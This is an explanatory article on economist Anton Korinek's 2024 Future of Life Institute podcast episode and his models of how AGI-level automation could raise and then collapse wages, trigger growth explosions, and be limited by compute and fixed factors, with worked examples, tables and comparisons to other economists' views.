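# Anton Korinek on the Future of Life Institute Podcast (2024): the economics of an intelligence explosion

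## The 2024 interview and its view of work as computing tasks

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who studies how advanced AI could affect wages, growth and the distribution of income. He discussed that work with host Gus Docker in *Anton Korinek on Automating Work and the Economics of an Intelligence Explosion*, the 21 June 2024 episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, including AI. Most of the conversation is about the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. Its arrival would raise the question of what happens to people who live on their wages.

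The episode has nine chapters, the last of which starts at 1:09:28. Five concern work: automation and wages, complexity for people and machines, Moravec's paradox, whether people can switch careers, and the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work. A 13-minute chapter covers the economics of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which then produces better AI. The other three cover universal basic income, market structure in the AI industry, and jobs that society might keep for people out of nostalgia.

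The Institute's page gives chapter times but no transcript. The account of Korinek's arguments below therefore draws mainly on *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a paper he released with his Virginia colleague Donghyun Suh three months before the episode, and also on his other papers, lectures and interviews.

Korinek grew up in Austria, where he taught himself programming and studied neural networks as a teenager, according to Sablik (2025) in *Anton Korinek*, an interview for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. He went into economics instead, took his doctorate at Columbia in 2007 and spent his early career on financial crises. Cole (2026) writes in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that he switched to AI in 2015, when the technology was improving quickly and he had just become a father. He warned his future colleagues at Virginia about the switch before joining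 them.

By late 2025, Korinek sat on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic then hired him, on leave from the University of Virginia, to lead research on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) reported the appointment in March 2026. An AI company has a stake in how much the public expects of AI. The 2024 framework predates this job, and its message about wages does little to promote AI, but assumptions in the 2026 papers that make AI's effects larger deserve closer scrutiny.

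### Capital, labor and the input that runs short

Economists usually describe production as a combination of two inputs, labor and capital. Labor is the work people do. Capital is roughly everything else used in production, including factories, machines and vehicles, as well as computers, robots and AI systems. The labor share is the part of total income that pays for work. Korinek puts it at about two-thirds in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), while *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 percent.

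Total pay can hold steady even when the labor share falls. In the most extreme scenario of that 2026 paper, the share drops from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, while gross domestic product (the total value of goods and services) is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, singles out this arithmetic as the central point. But in the same scenario, the wage in office and professional work is 11.5 percent below its path without AI, while the wage in all other work is 34 percent above.

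What an input earns depends on how scarce it is. Korinek (2024) explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that economists call anything with a price above zero scarce, however plentiful it is. Wages depend on how scarce labor is relative to the inputs it works with. Suppose a bakery has ten ovens and two bakers, each of whom can mind two ovens. An eleventh oven would stand idle, but a third baker would bring two more ovens into use. The extra output from one more unit of an input is its marginal product, and in a competitive market employers bid pay up to about that level. The bakers are therefore paid well, while another oven would sell for little.

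Korinek reads economic history as a series of such shortages. In the Malthusian age, before the Industrial Revolution, people produced output Y from land T and labor L, with technology A that barely advanced:

Y = A · F(T, L)

Here F is a production function, a rule that gives the output from any combination of inputs. The supply of land was fixed, but the population grew until an additional worker produced just enough to survive on. Whenever output rose, the population caught up. Those who controlled the land held the power, and in purely economic terms one person more or less made no difference.

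In the industrial age capital K takes the place of land:

Y = A · F(K, L)

Factories can make more machines, but the number of workers grows slowly, so labor became the bottleneck. Output in advanced countries rose about 20-fold, and so did the average return to labor. In a late 2025 lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek attributes modern living standards to this shortage of workers. His explanation implies that those living standards could be at risk if the shortage ends.

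AGI would end it. The equation becomes

Y = A · F(K, L + M)

where M stands for machines that do what workers do, meaning AI compute (the computing resources that train or run AI systems) and robots. Most of the argument sits in the plus sign. A unit of machine work counts for the same as a unit of human work, so labor becomes reproducible: a firm that wants more of it can start up another server farm or build another robot. People are no less capable than before, but they are no longer what everyone is short of, and competition pulls the wage for a job towards the cost of the machine that can do it.

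The plus sign also depends on capable robots. Korinek assumes that machines able to do any physical work will follow soon after AGI, though he concedes in a footnote that robots capable of every human task will probably take more than five years. That concession is a big one because, by his own estimate in the 2025 lecture, only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is purely cognitive. Until capable robots exist in large numbers, the industrial-age equation still fits most jobs.

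### Jobs as bundles of small tasks

The three equations show where the economy might end up but not how it would get there. To describe the path, Korinek and Suh divide jobs into very small pieces, which lets them represent an economy where machines can do some human work but not all of it.

O\*NET, a US database of occupations, lists "teach theories, principles, and methods of economics" among the top five tasks of an economist. Korinek and Suh regard this as far too coarse. Teaching a course means planning it, recalling theories, arranging them into a structure, preparing slides, speaking, understanding and answering students' questions, and writing, handing out and grading problem sets, all while keeping track of the plan. It may also mean telling from students' faces who is lost. They call these pieces "atomistic" tasks. A machine might be able to hand out problem sets decades before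 it can recognize a puzzled face, so automation takes over a job one task at a time.

Korinek and Suh also assume that the pieces don't change. Economists often respond to worries about automation by saying that technology creates new kinds of work as it destroys old ones. Korinek and Suh accept this for jobs as people normally describe them, but argue that new jobs recombine old pieces. For example, the new occupation of prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI models, consists of defining what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result, judging it and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did before generative AI existed. If they are right, new occupations offer no lasting protection from automation, because a machine that can perform every piece can also perform the new combinations.

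This is an assumption, because nobody has drawn up the full list of pieces. Korinek's later model with colleagues differs mostly in how finely it divides work into tasks. It includes a setting for how many new labor tasks appear for each automated one, which might look like a retreat from the assumption. But a task in that model is something like reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, which is close to the O\*NET level, and the 2024 paper also predicts new tasks at that level.

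The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can replace another in production. Korinek and Suh assume it is below one for tasks, which makes each task a poor replacement for the others. For example, making twice as many slides for a course does not make up for leaving the grading undone. As long as some necessary tasks still need people, the supply of human labor can limit how much gets produced, which is a source of high pay.

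### Difficulty, measured in compute

Korinek and Suh then order the tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine needs to perform each one. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic on a computer. The automation threshold is the highest task complexity that machines can handle at a given time. Either capital or labor can do tasks below the threshold, but only labor can do those above it.

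In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that some tasks that feel effortless to humans are very demanding for machines, and vice versa, which is known as Moravec's paradox. Adding two numbers takes a basic computer one FLOP, while a human brain, which didn't evolve for arithmetic, probably uses the equivalent of billions. Vision feels effortless, but it occupies a large amount of grey matter and needs a great deal of computation, as does walking on two legs over uneven ground. The paradox means that neither prestige nor years of schooling is a good guide to which work machines will take over first.

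This view also lets Korinek and Suh treat much physical work as a computing problem, although someone still has to build the robots. A robot that stumbles may have good legs but too little computing power. Consistent with this, Korinek told Sablik in 2025 that robots with advanced "brains" were suddenly working much better than before.

Korinek and Suh assume that the threshold rises exponentially, at a rate set outside the model. In support, they note that the performance of leading chips has doubled about every two years (Moore's law), and that the compute used to train the most advanced AI systems has doubled about every six months, a 16-fold increase in two years. The second trend tracks the compute used to *train* a system, but they define a task's complexity by the compute needed to *perform* it. More training compute has tended to bring more capability, so the trend is relevant evidence,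 but it does not directly measure how fast the threshold moves.

Compute is not the only obstacle to automation. Korinek gives the example of restoring antique clocks, where much of the know-how is implicit and a machine would need training and practice to learn it, though he expects that to happen quickly. Laws can also prevent automation, since a judge has to be a natural person however much compute is available. Korinek and Suh treat tasks that society declines to automate as if they were too complex to automate. This keeps the model simple, but it means that "complexity" partly reflects political choices.

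### Does human work have an upper limit?

The model's long-run results depend on whether human tasks keep getting harder without limit or there is a hardest one.

If there is no upper limit, the share of tasks that still need people shrinks by a constant percentage each year in the version that Korinek and Suh simulate. At an illustrative 2 percent a year, half of today's human-only tasks would be left after 35 years and a quarter after 70, and there would always be some. If there is a limit, the share in their simulations shrinks by a constant *amount* each year. If that amount were one-twentieth of the original tasks, none would be left after 20 years. Whether wages can keep rising depends heavily on whether there is a limit.

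The case for an endless tail is mostly historical. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, notes that it matches experience since the Industrial Revolution, as machines took over simple mechanical and mental tasks and people moved on to more complex ones. But an economy with an upper limit on task complexity would have produced much the same history so far, because workers can keep moving to harder tasks while the threshold is far below the hardest one. Two centuries of successful adjustment are therefore weak evidence about whether the supply of harder tasks ever runs out.

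The argument for a limit on the complexity of tasks people can perform treats the brain as a system that processes sights, sounds and other signals into actions, thoughts and feelings. On this view, creativity, intuition and emotion also result from computation, however intricate. Because the brain is a physical organ with finite capacity, there must be a most complex task it can perform. Korinek added in 2023 that, by many measures, the computational complexity of leading AI models was already close to that of the human brain.

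Someone could reject the premise that everything a worker contributes is computation. Even if the premise is true, it doesn't establish when machines could do every human task. Moravec's paradox shows that brains and machines can need very different amounts of compute for the same task, so a machine that matches the brain's raw capacity may still be unable to do the hardest human task. In the model, machines eventually can do that task because the threshold for what they can do grows exponentially, and so passes any fixed limit. The conclusion requires both a finite brain and unending growth in computing, and the growth seems the less secure assumption.

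If people insist on human priests, judges and lawmakers, some work will stay with humans no matter how capable machines become. The economic effect is the same as that of an endless tail of tasks, so defenders of the endless tail need not believe that human brains have infinite capacity.

Korinek does not claim to know which picture is correct. In 2023 he gave a probability above 10 percent to each of three futures: business as usual, AGI within 20 years, and AGI within five. He gave the same probabilities in his October 2024 lecture *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, but the fastest case was now three to five years. He and Suh hoped, in a footnote, that at least some of the tasks in writing economics papers lie far out in the tail, but added that this might be wishful thinking. In 2025 he told Sablik that the reasoning models available since about the previous autumn had become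 very good at formal mathematics and were saving him a lot of time on derivations and proofs.

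## Why automation could first raise wages and then collapse them

Korinek and Suh derive wages from how much capital and labor each task receives. When machines become able to do another task, firms can use plentiful capital where they previously needed scarce workers, so output rises and the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Korinek and Suh call this upward push on wages the productivity effect. But the people who used to do that task move to the ones machines can't do, and as more workers crowd into fewer tasks, each additional worker adds less output. They call this downward push on wages the displacement effect.

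Investment affects wages more slowly. Automation raises the return on capital, which gives people a reason to save and build more machines. With more machines per worker, labor becomes scarce again and wages rise. Over time, wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

### A worked example

Let P be the share of tasks that machines can do. Each automated task gets K/P units of capital, and each human-only task gets L/(1 − P) units of labor. As long as an automated task gets more capital than a human-only task gets labor, labor is the scarcer input and earns more per unit. The two amounts become equal when

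P = K/(K + L)

Past this tipping point, firms put some people on tasks that machines can also do, and the wage for a unit of labor collapses to exactly what a unit of capital earns. The wage need not reach zero, but workers no longer earn extra for being scarce.

Take an economy with ten units of capital, one unit of labor, productivity of 1 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Up to the tipping point, Korinek and Suh's formulas for output Y and the wage w reduce to

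Y = 1 / (P²/10 + (1 − P)²)

w = (Y(1 − P))²

| Share of tasks automated (P) | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 3.64 | 3.31 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 0.70 | 7.19 | 4.66 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.80 | 9.62 | 3.70 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 0.90 | 10.99 | 1.21 | 0.98 | 11% |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 11.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9% |

At first machines can't do any of the tasks, so output is only 1. Workers then get most of the benefit of automation until the wage peaks near P = 0.70. Between 0.70 and 0.80, output grows by a third while the wage falls by a fifth. At 0.90, a tenth of all tasks still need people, but the wage is already about three-quarters below its peak. The wage returns to 1 at the tipping point, when output is 11 times its starting level.

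The tipping point depends only on the amounts of capital and labor, but the elasticity of substitution changes how wages move on the way there. Korinek and Suh work through a case with the same capital and labor but an elasticity of 0.2, which makes tasks much poorer substitutes for one another. In that case, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent. So when tasks depend more heavily on each other, wages rise for longer and then fall more abruptly.

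More capital can raise wages and let automation go further before they collapse. If the example economy had 30 units of capital instead of 10, the wage at P = 0.80 would be about 10.6 instead of 3.7, and the tipping point would move from 0.91 to 0.97. But if machines can do every task, no amount of investment makes labor scarce again.

### Four simulated futures

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths. All four start with machines able to do about 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving 66 percent of income, and they share the same settings for productivity, saving and wear on machines. They differ only in the assumed distribution of task complexity, and therefore in how quickly machines take over the remaining human-only tasks.

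In the business-as-usual case, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human-only tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages rise almost as fast. If AGI arrives in 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before full automation, and output growth settles at 18 percent a year. If it arrives in five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth case, a burst of automation leaves an endless tail of tasks that only humans can do. Wages collapse early, but capital keeps accumulating, and around year 9 labor becomes scarce enough for wages to start growing again, though they are still far below their earlier level.

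With Korinek and Suh's settings, the wage starts at about 1.40 and ends at 0.50, roughly 64 percent lower.

Much of this comes directly from the assumptions. Korinek and Suh took the 20-year and five-year dates from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so the simulations are not evidence of when AGI will arrive. The late recovery comes from their assumption of an endless tail of human tasks. The 18 percent growth rate comes from the assumption that, once automation is complete, a unit of capital produces half a unit of output every year.

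The collapse in wages comes before machines can do the last task. If there is a hardest human task, the collapse comes however much people save. Even if human-only tasks never run out, wages may not rise. With the simulation's settings, long-run wage growth is fastest when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining human-only tasks each year. Above 18 percent, automation outpaces investment and wages collapse.

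All workers in these simulations are alike and earn the same wage. In an extension where workers differ, Korinek and Suh find that a shrinking group of superstars could earn ever more while automation devalues most people's work.

### New jobs and new careers

Economists often answer fears about automation by pointing to the lump of labor fallacy and saying that people replaced by machines can do something else. Korinek and Suh's model is consistent with this, since everyone in it still has work even after wages collapse. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that a job can always be created for someone who will accept an arbitrarily low wage. Korinek told Sablik that economists have spent 200 years fighting the fallacy, which makes it hard for them to change course if technological unemployment becomes a real concern for other reasons.

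Switching careers works better for one displaced worker than for all of them. An accountant may do well to retrain as a nurse, but if most office workers do the same, nurses' pay will fall. The model already assumes that people switch instantly and at no cost, and the displacement effect comes from workers moving into the tasks that remain. In the worked example, each human-only task has two units of labor when half of all tasks are automated and ten when 90 percent are.

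In practice, workers are slow to switch occupations, which adds unemployment to the problem. Korinek and colleagues report that only about 10 percent of unemployed American managers and professionals who find work leave "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). The figure is 28 percent for sales and office workers.

### Comparative advantage

In the harder case, AI is better than people at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could still have well-paid work even then, because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less to do it than others would.

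In Smith's example, a gigaflop of computing power can provide a doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. Using the gigaflop for the appointment would sacrifice $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense for the human to see the patient. He adds that cheaper computing doesn't defeat the argument, because a richer society would find more valuable things for AI to do.

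Korinek replies that comparative advantage shows only that both sides gain from trade, and doesn't determine the terms of trade, meaning how much each side gets for what it offers. Horses still have a comparative advantage over humans in some tasks, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

Smith's own numbers illustrate the reply. If computing became so plentiful that the gigaflop rented for $10, an AI appointment would cost $10. Since that appointment is worth five of the human doctor's, she could charge no more than about $2 for each of hers. She would still have a comparative advantage and could still find patients, but she couldn't live on the fees.

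So the disagreement is about whether computing power stays expensive relative to human work. Comparative advantage gives people work to sell, but whether that work pays well depends on how scarce AI is. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that his argument depends on some constraint that applies to AI and not to people, such as a shortage of compute or legal limits on the land and energy that data centers use. He also favors some limits of this kind. His position is therefore much closer to Korinek's than its title suggests.

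Wages could fall further than in Korinek and Suh's main model, where they stop falling at the return on a unit of capital. Barnett separates AI workers from the factories, roads and railways they use. If AI workers multiply much faster than everything else, each worker, human or artificial, has less to work with and adds less to output. His personal guess is that there is about a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, although he also thinks faster innovation could keep wages up for many years. Even if wages fell that low, people might also live on dividends or government support.

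### Bottlenecks

Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, expects automation to leave valuable work for people. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026), he compares the economy to a family that can't leave for Thanksgiving dinner until the slowest person has put on their shoes. Computers run statistical regressions far faster than people can, but economics hasn't advanced nearly as much because other steps hold it back. Jones argues that people who can do those steps will earn good money.

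Bottlenecks are also why wages rise at all in the worked example of Korinek and Suh's model. But at P = 0.90 the wage is only 1.21, even though people still do every bottleneck task. Bottleneck work pays well when few workers are available to do it, and automation keeps pushing more workers into it. Jones's advice therefore holds as long as labor as a whole stays scarce. He thinks it will, since nothing in history suggests that machines could replace all labor at once. If they did, he says, output would be enormous and the problem would be how to distribute it, which is close to Korinek's own view.

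Jones worries more about mediocre AI. If a company replaces its call center staff with a system that is only slightly cheaper and gives worse service, the workers lose their jobs and customers gain almost nothing. Very good AI would at least make services much cheaper, so everyone's income would buy more. Korinek and colleagues find the same danger in their 2026 model. In one scenario, where AI replaces many workers for a moderate gain and capital is slow to expand, GDP in 2030 is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but compensating workers in cognitive occupations would use up 84 percent of that increase.

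### The 2026 scenarios

That model, from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, covers a much shorter period than the 2024 one and has more detail about the labor market. In it, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of American workers. Its effect on productivity depends on how many tasks it can help with, how often people use it for them, and how much it saves each time. Other parameters set how much of this use replaces workers, how many new tasks appear, and how hard it is to change occupation. Wages in cognitive jobs adjust slowly, so part of the harm to workers is unemployment.

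Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their three scenarios. The table shows the results for the start of 2030, with percentage differences relative to a path without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
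| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, labor receives a smaller share of a much larger GDP, so total labor income is almost unchanged. The average wage is almost 10 percent higher, but fewer people earn wages.

This differs from the wage collapse in the 2024 model. In the worked example, the labor share drops from 91 to 65 percent as P goes from 0.50 to 0.70, but the wage rises by 41 percent. The extreme scenario resembles that stretch of the example. Its model leaves out advances in robotics, so construction workers and electricians remain scarce and their wages go up. The capital stock also ends up 56 percent larger, which supports wages, as the 2024 model would predict.

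The result depends a good deal on this growth in capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what it earns. They acknowledge that saving at historical rates would not provide that much capital in five years, but argue that companies can finance computing equipment on world markets and build it in a year or two. If capital grows by only 1 percent instead, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2 percent lower than it would be without AI, and the gain in GDP shrinks from 32 to 21 percent. The assumption makes AI look both more productive and better for workers, which matters because Anthropic published the paper.

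Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030 and displaced workers to need about eight months to find new jobs. When the researchers fed each person's answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, with about 30 percent expecting AI to save no time even on suitable tasks and 49 percent expecting it to cut the time at least in half. These public expectations are weak evidence about what AI will do.

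### Evidence from the US economy in late 2026

So far, AI's effects on American jobs and wages have been hard to see in economy-wide data. Korinek and colleagues call them "relatively muted" and describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed. The data can't yet show whether AI will change little or a large change has just begun, because the paper's starting values imply that AI performed only about 1.4 percent of the economy's work tasks in mid-2026. The paper's three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

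The labor share is also hard to interpret. Employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income. The gap between this figure and the 60 percent in the scenarios doesn't show that labor's share has already fallen by ten percentage points, because employee compensation excludes what self-employed people earn from their work, and researchers differ in what they count as total income.

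Even a clear fall in labor's share would not show that AI was the cause. The US labor share fell by slightly more than four points in the four decades after 1980, mostly before generative AI existed. Large profits at companies that sell chips and computing services would also lower labor's share, even if AI had replaced no workers. A better sign of the process in these models would be falling pay and employment in cognitive occupations relative to other work. Korinek said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are growing. Anthropic's economists warn, however, that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signals.

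## How AI could speed up growth, and where compute limits it

In the simulations where AGI arrives, output ends up growing by 18 percent a year, even though the only technical progress is that machines can do more tasks. Once machines can do every task, they can also build more machines, and the economy grows by investing part of its output in them each year. Output doubles about every four years, but the growth rate stays constant.

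An intelligence explosion happens within AI research, whereas a growth explosion is a continuing rise in the growth rate of the whole economy's output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2024) similarly distinguishes capital that can "self-replicate" from capital that can "self-improve".

Any of these can happen without the others. Robots that build copies of themselves would speed up growth without inventing anything. An AI company could improve its models faster and faster while slow power plant construction and clinical trials held back the rest of the economy. Growth could also explode without AI improving itself, if machines sped up research in fields like medicine and materials. Korinek and Suh model this last case. Their automation threshold rises at a set pace however much research gets done, and they leave the intelligence explosion to future work.

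### The condition for a growth explosion

Let G be the share of research tasks that machines can do, and P the share of production tasks. A third number, t, measures how past knowledge affects new discovery. If t is above zero, earlier discoveries make new ones easier. If it is below zero, they make new ones harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Korinek and Suh show that growth explodes when

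G / ((1 − P)(1 − t)) > 1

The left side measures how strongly improvements in technology feed back on themselves. Better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, and some of that capital does research. The table shows the steps in one pass through this loop, starting with a 1 percent improvement in technology, with G = 0.5 and t = −1.

| | P = 0.5 | P = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial improvement in technology | 1% | 1% |
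| Eventual rise in output and capital | 2% | 5% |
| Rise in research input | 1% | 2.5% |
| Further improvement in technology | 0.5% | 1.25% |

When half of production is automated (P = 0.5), each round is half the size of the one before, and the loop fades. Rounds start to grow once P passes 0.75, so at 80 percent automation each is larger than the last. As P gets close to 1, rounds grow even if machines do only a little of the research and ideas are very hard to find, because almost nothing stops output from being turned into more capital.

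The proof needs strong simplifications. Saving is a constant share of output, and capital never wears out and is split between research and production in fixed proportions. One fixed group of people can only do research, and another only production. Most importantly, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, whereas Korinek and Suh set it at 0.5 in their wage simulations. At one, enough machine work can always make up for scarce human work, so there are no real bottlenecks.

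Under these assumptions, output becomes infinite within a finite time, which can't literally happen. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that even the mathematical version is harder to reach than economic models suggest, because the time each loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every round in the right-hand column took a year, technology would improve by 1 percent in the first year, 1.25 percent in the second and 1.56 percent in the third. Growth would keep speeding up but never become infinite. This seems more realistic, because training models and building chip factories take time.

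### Why wages can rise again

In the AGI simulations, the wage falls from about 1.40 to 0.50, which is the level of technology. Once labor is no longer scarce, a worker and a unit of capital each earn that amount. If automated research improves technology, the wage rises with it, even while labor's share of income keeps shrinking.

Technology would have to reach 2.8 times its starting level to bring the wage back to 1.40. That would take about 52 years if technology grew 2 percent a year, and about 11 years if it grew 10 percent a year.

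This recovery depends on technology making people more productive at the same rate as machines, and that assumption may be too optimistic. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people. They find that people's own improvement, together with all other general progress, added roughly nothing. If automated research mostly produces better machines, workers who compete with those machines could miss much of the gain.

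### Compute as a temporary shortage

Korinek and Suh's main model assumes that capital can move freely between tasks, so a newly automated task gets the machines it needs at once. In an extension, they treat compute as capital that can do only the tasks it was built for, so there isn't enough compute after a burst of automation.

Suppose AI suddenly becomes able to draft contracts, but there is only enough compute for a tenth of the drafting. People still do the rest, so the compute that replaces an hour of human drafting rents for an hour's wage. That is far more than other equipment earns, so all new investment goes into compute. As compute accumulates, people leave drafting and crowd into other work, which pushes wages down.

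Wages stop falling and start rising once compute does all the drafting. More compute then displaces no more workers, but it makes contracts more plentiful, which raises the value of the remaining human work. The return on compute drops sharply until it matches the return on other capital. After that, investors spread their money across all kinds of equipment, treating compute like any other.

So this model predicts very high returns on AI chips early on, and those returns don't show that compute will stay scarce. Korinek and Suh do warn that the adjustment may take a long time. It could also start again each time AI learns to do another large group of tasks. Supply is growing quickly, though. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022.

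### Compute for experiments

AI research itself needs compute, and a shortage could slow an intelligence explosion even if the rest of the economy had plenty. A company that automates its researchers can run thousands of copies of them, but testing an idea often means training a model, and the copies would all share the same chips. If training runs take half of a project's time, even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed.

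Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of the work becomes almost instant, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, applies the law to the work left for human researchers. It assumes that AI never fully automates AI research. Automating 90 percent speeds up that work at most tenfold, and automating 99 percent speeds it up at most a hundredfold. The model took about 15 hours to build and write up, so its forecast of about 2032 deserves less weight than its reasoning.

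Research labor can replace some experiments. Good researchers choose better ones or get an answer from a smaller model, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more tests. The speed of progress again depends on elasticity, in this case how easily research labor can substitute for experiments. If it substitutes well, software could improve very quickly on existing chips; otherwise, the supply of chips limits how fast it improves.

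Even then, the loop might slow down. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, this depends on the returns to software research, which fall as the easy improvements run out and as more researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Progress speeds up only if returns are high enough to outweigh both effects, and it slows anyway as software nears the limit of what a given amount of compute can do. When the host of Clearer Thinking asked Korinek for the best argument against a growth explosion, he gave a related one, that beyond some level extra intelligence may take a lot of resources and achieve little.

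### Fixed factors

Firms can build more chips, but they can't create more of the minerals that chips require. Korinek and Suh call such inputs fixed factors. Their other examples include land, space and solar radiation, and they suggest that matter or energy may be the ultimate limit.

In the business-as-usual simulation, wages rise forever. Adding a fixed factor that receives 10 percent of income makes wages peak after about 10 years and labor lose its scarcity after 25, even though there are always tasks that only people can do.

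Even a 10 percent share matters this much because doubling all machines and workers now raises output by only 87 percent, so each new machine earns a little less than the one before. Eventually another machine isn't worth buying and the capital stock stops growing, but automation continues and overtakes it. With Korinek and Suh's usual settings for saving and wear, the wage ends at 0.14, well below the 0.50 in the AGI simulations.

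A fixed factor also makes a growth explosion harder to start. If the same 10 percent share applies in the example with 80 percent of production automated, the ratio falls from 1.25 to 0.89 and the loop fades. Growth then explodes only after machines can do about 83 percent of production tasks. A limited supply of minerals would therefore delay the explosion but not prevent it, if other inputs can replace minerals fairly easily. If they can't, the supply of minerals would limit growth much more tightly. Korinek and Suh expect automated research to bring rapid progress and fixed factors to slow it eventually, but they don't model the two together.

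### Korinek's model of automated AI research

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth differ widely. Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year, by multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the savings on each task. Soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, Korinek estimated 1.5 points a year for a decade. In *Will AI transform economic growth?* (2026), Phillips and Korinek call Acemoglu's figure reasonable for the AI of 2024, but say it leaves out later progress and the feedback from using AI in AI research.

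Korinek's newer model, presented in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), centers on that feedback. It divides technology into sectors, including AI software, computer hardware and everything else. Progress in one sector helps research in the others. For example, better software helps design chips, and better chips run more software. Higher output also pays for more research and more compute. Growth explodes if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

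If AI automated 13 percent of workers' tasks in every sector, that would be enough for an explosion, and 8 percent would double long-run growth. These figures count tasks that people do today, so they aren't comparable with P, which includes everything machines already do. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward an explosion as automating one in the production of goods and services. Chip research has historically been very productive, with performance doubling every two years while the number of researchers grew by about 8 percent a year.

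In an illustrative simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years. The paper's abstract and the summary Korinek wrote with his coauthors also give six years, but in September 2026 he told Cole that full automation of AI research could bring a growth explosion "within as little as three years". Both periods start when AI research becomes fully automated, so neither is a forecast of a date. In April he had said he was relatively certain such growth would come, but couldn't say whether it would take three years or ten. He added that it would require much more automation of physical production as well.

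The 13 percent threshold and the six-year result both use an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out bottlenecks in the tasks only humans can do, and that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to explode. They find that growth can still explode with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Korinek was already advising Anthropic when he did this work, and an elasticity of one makes AI look more powerful.

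### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti's argument is about what happens when the elasticity is below one. Tasks are then like links in a chain, and output depends mostly on the weakest. They ask how much GDP would rise if machines became *infinitely* productive at some group of tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

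(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity | Gain from infinitely productive software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work (one-third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

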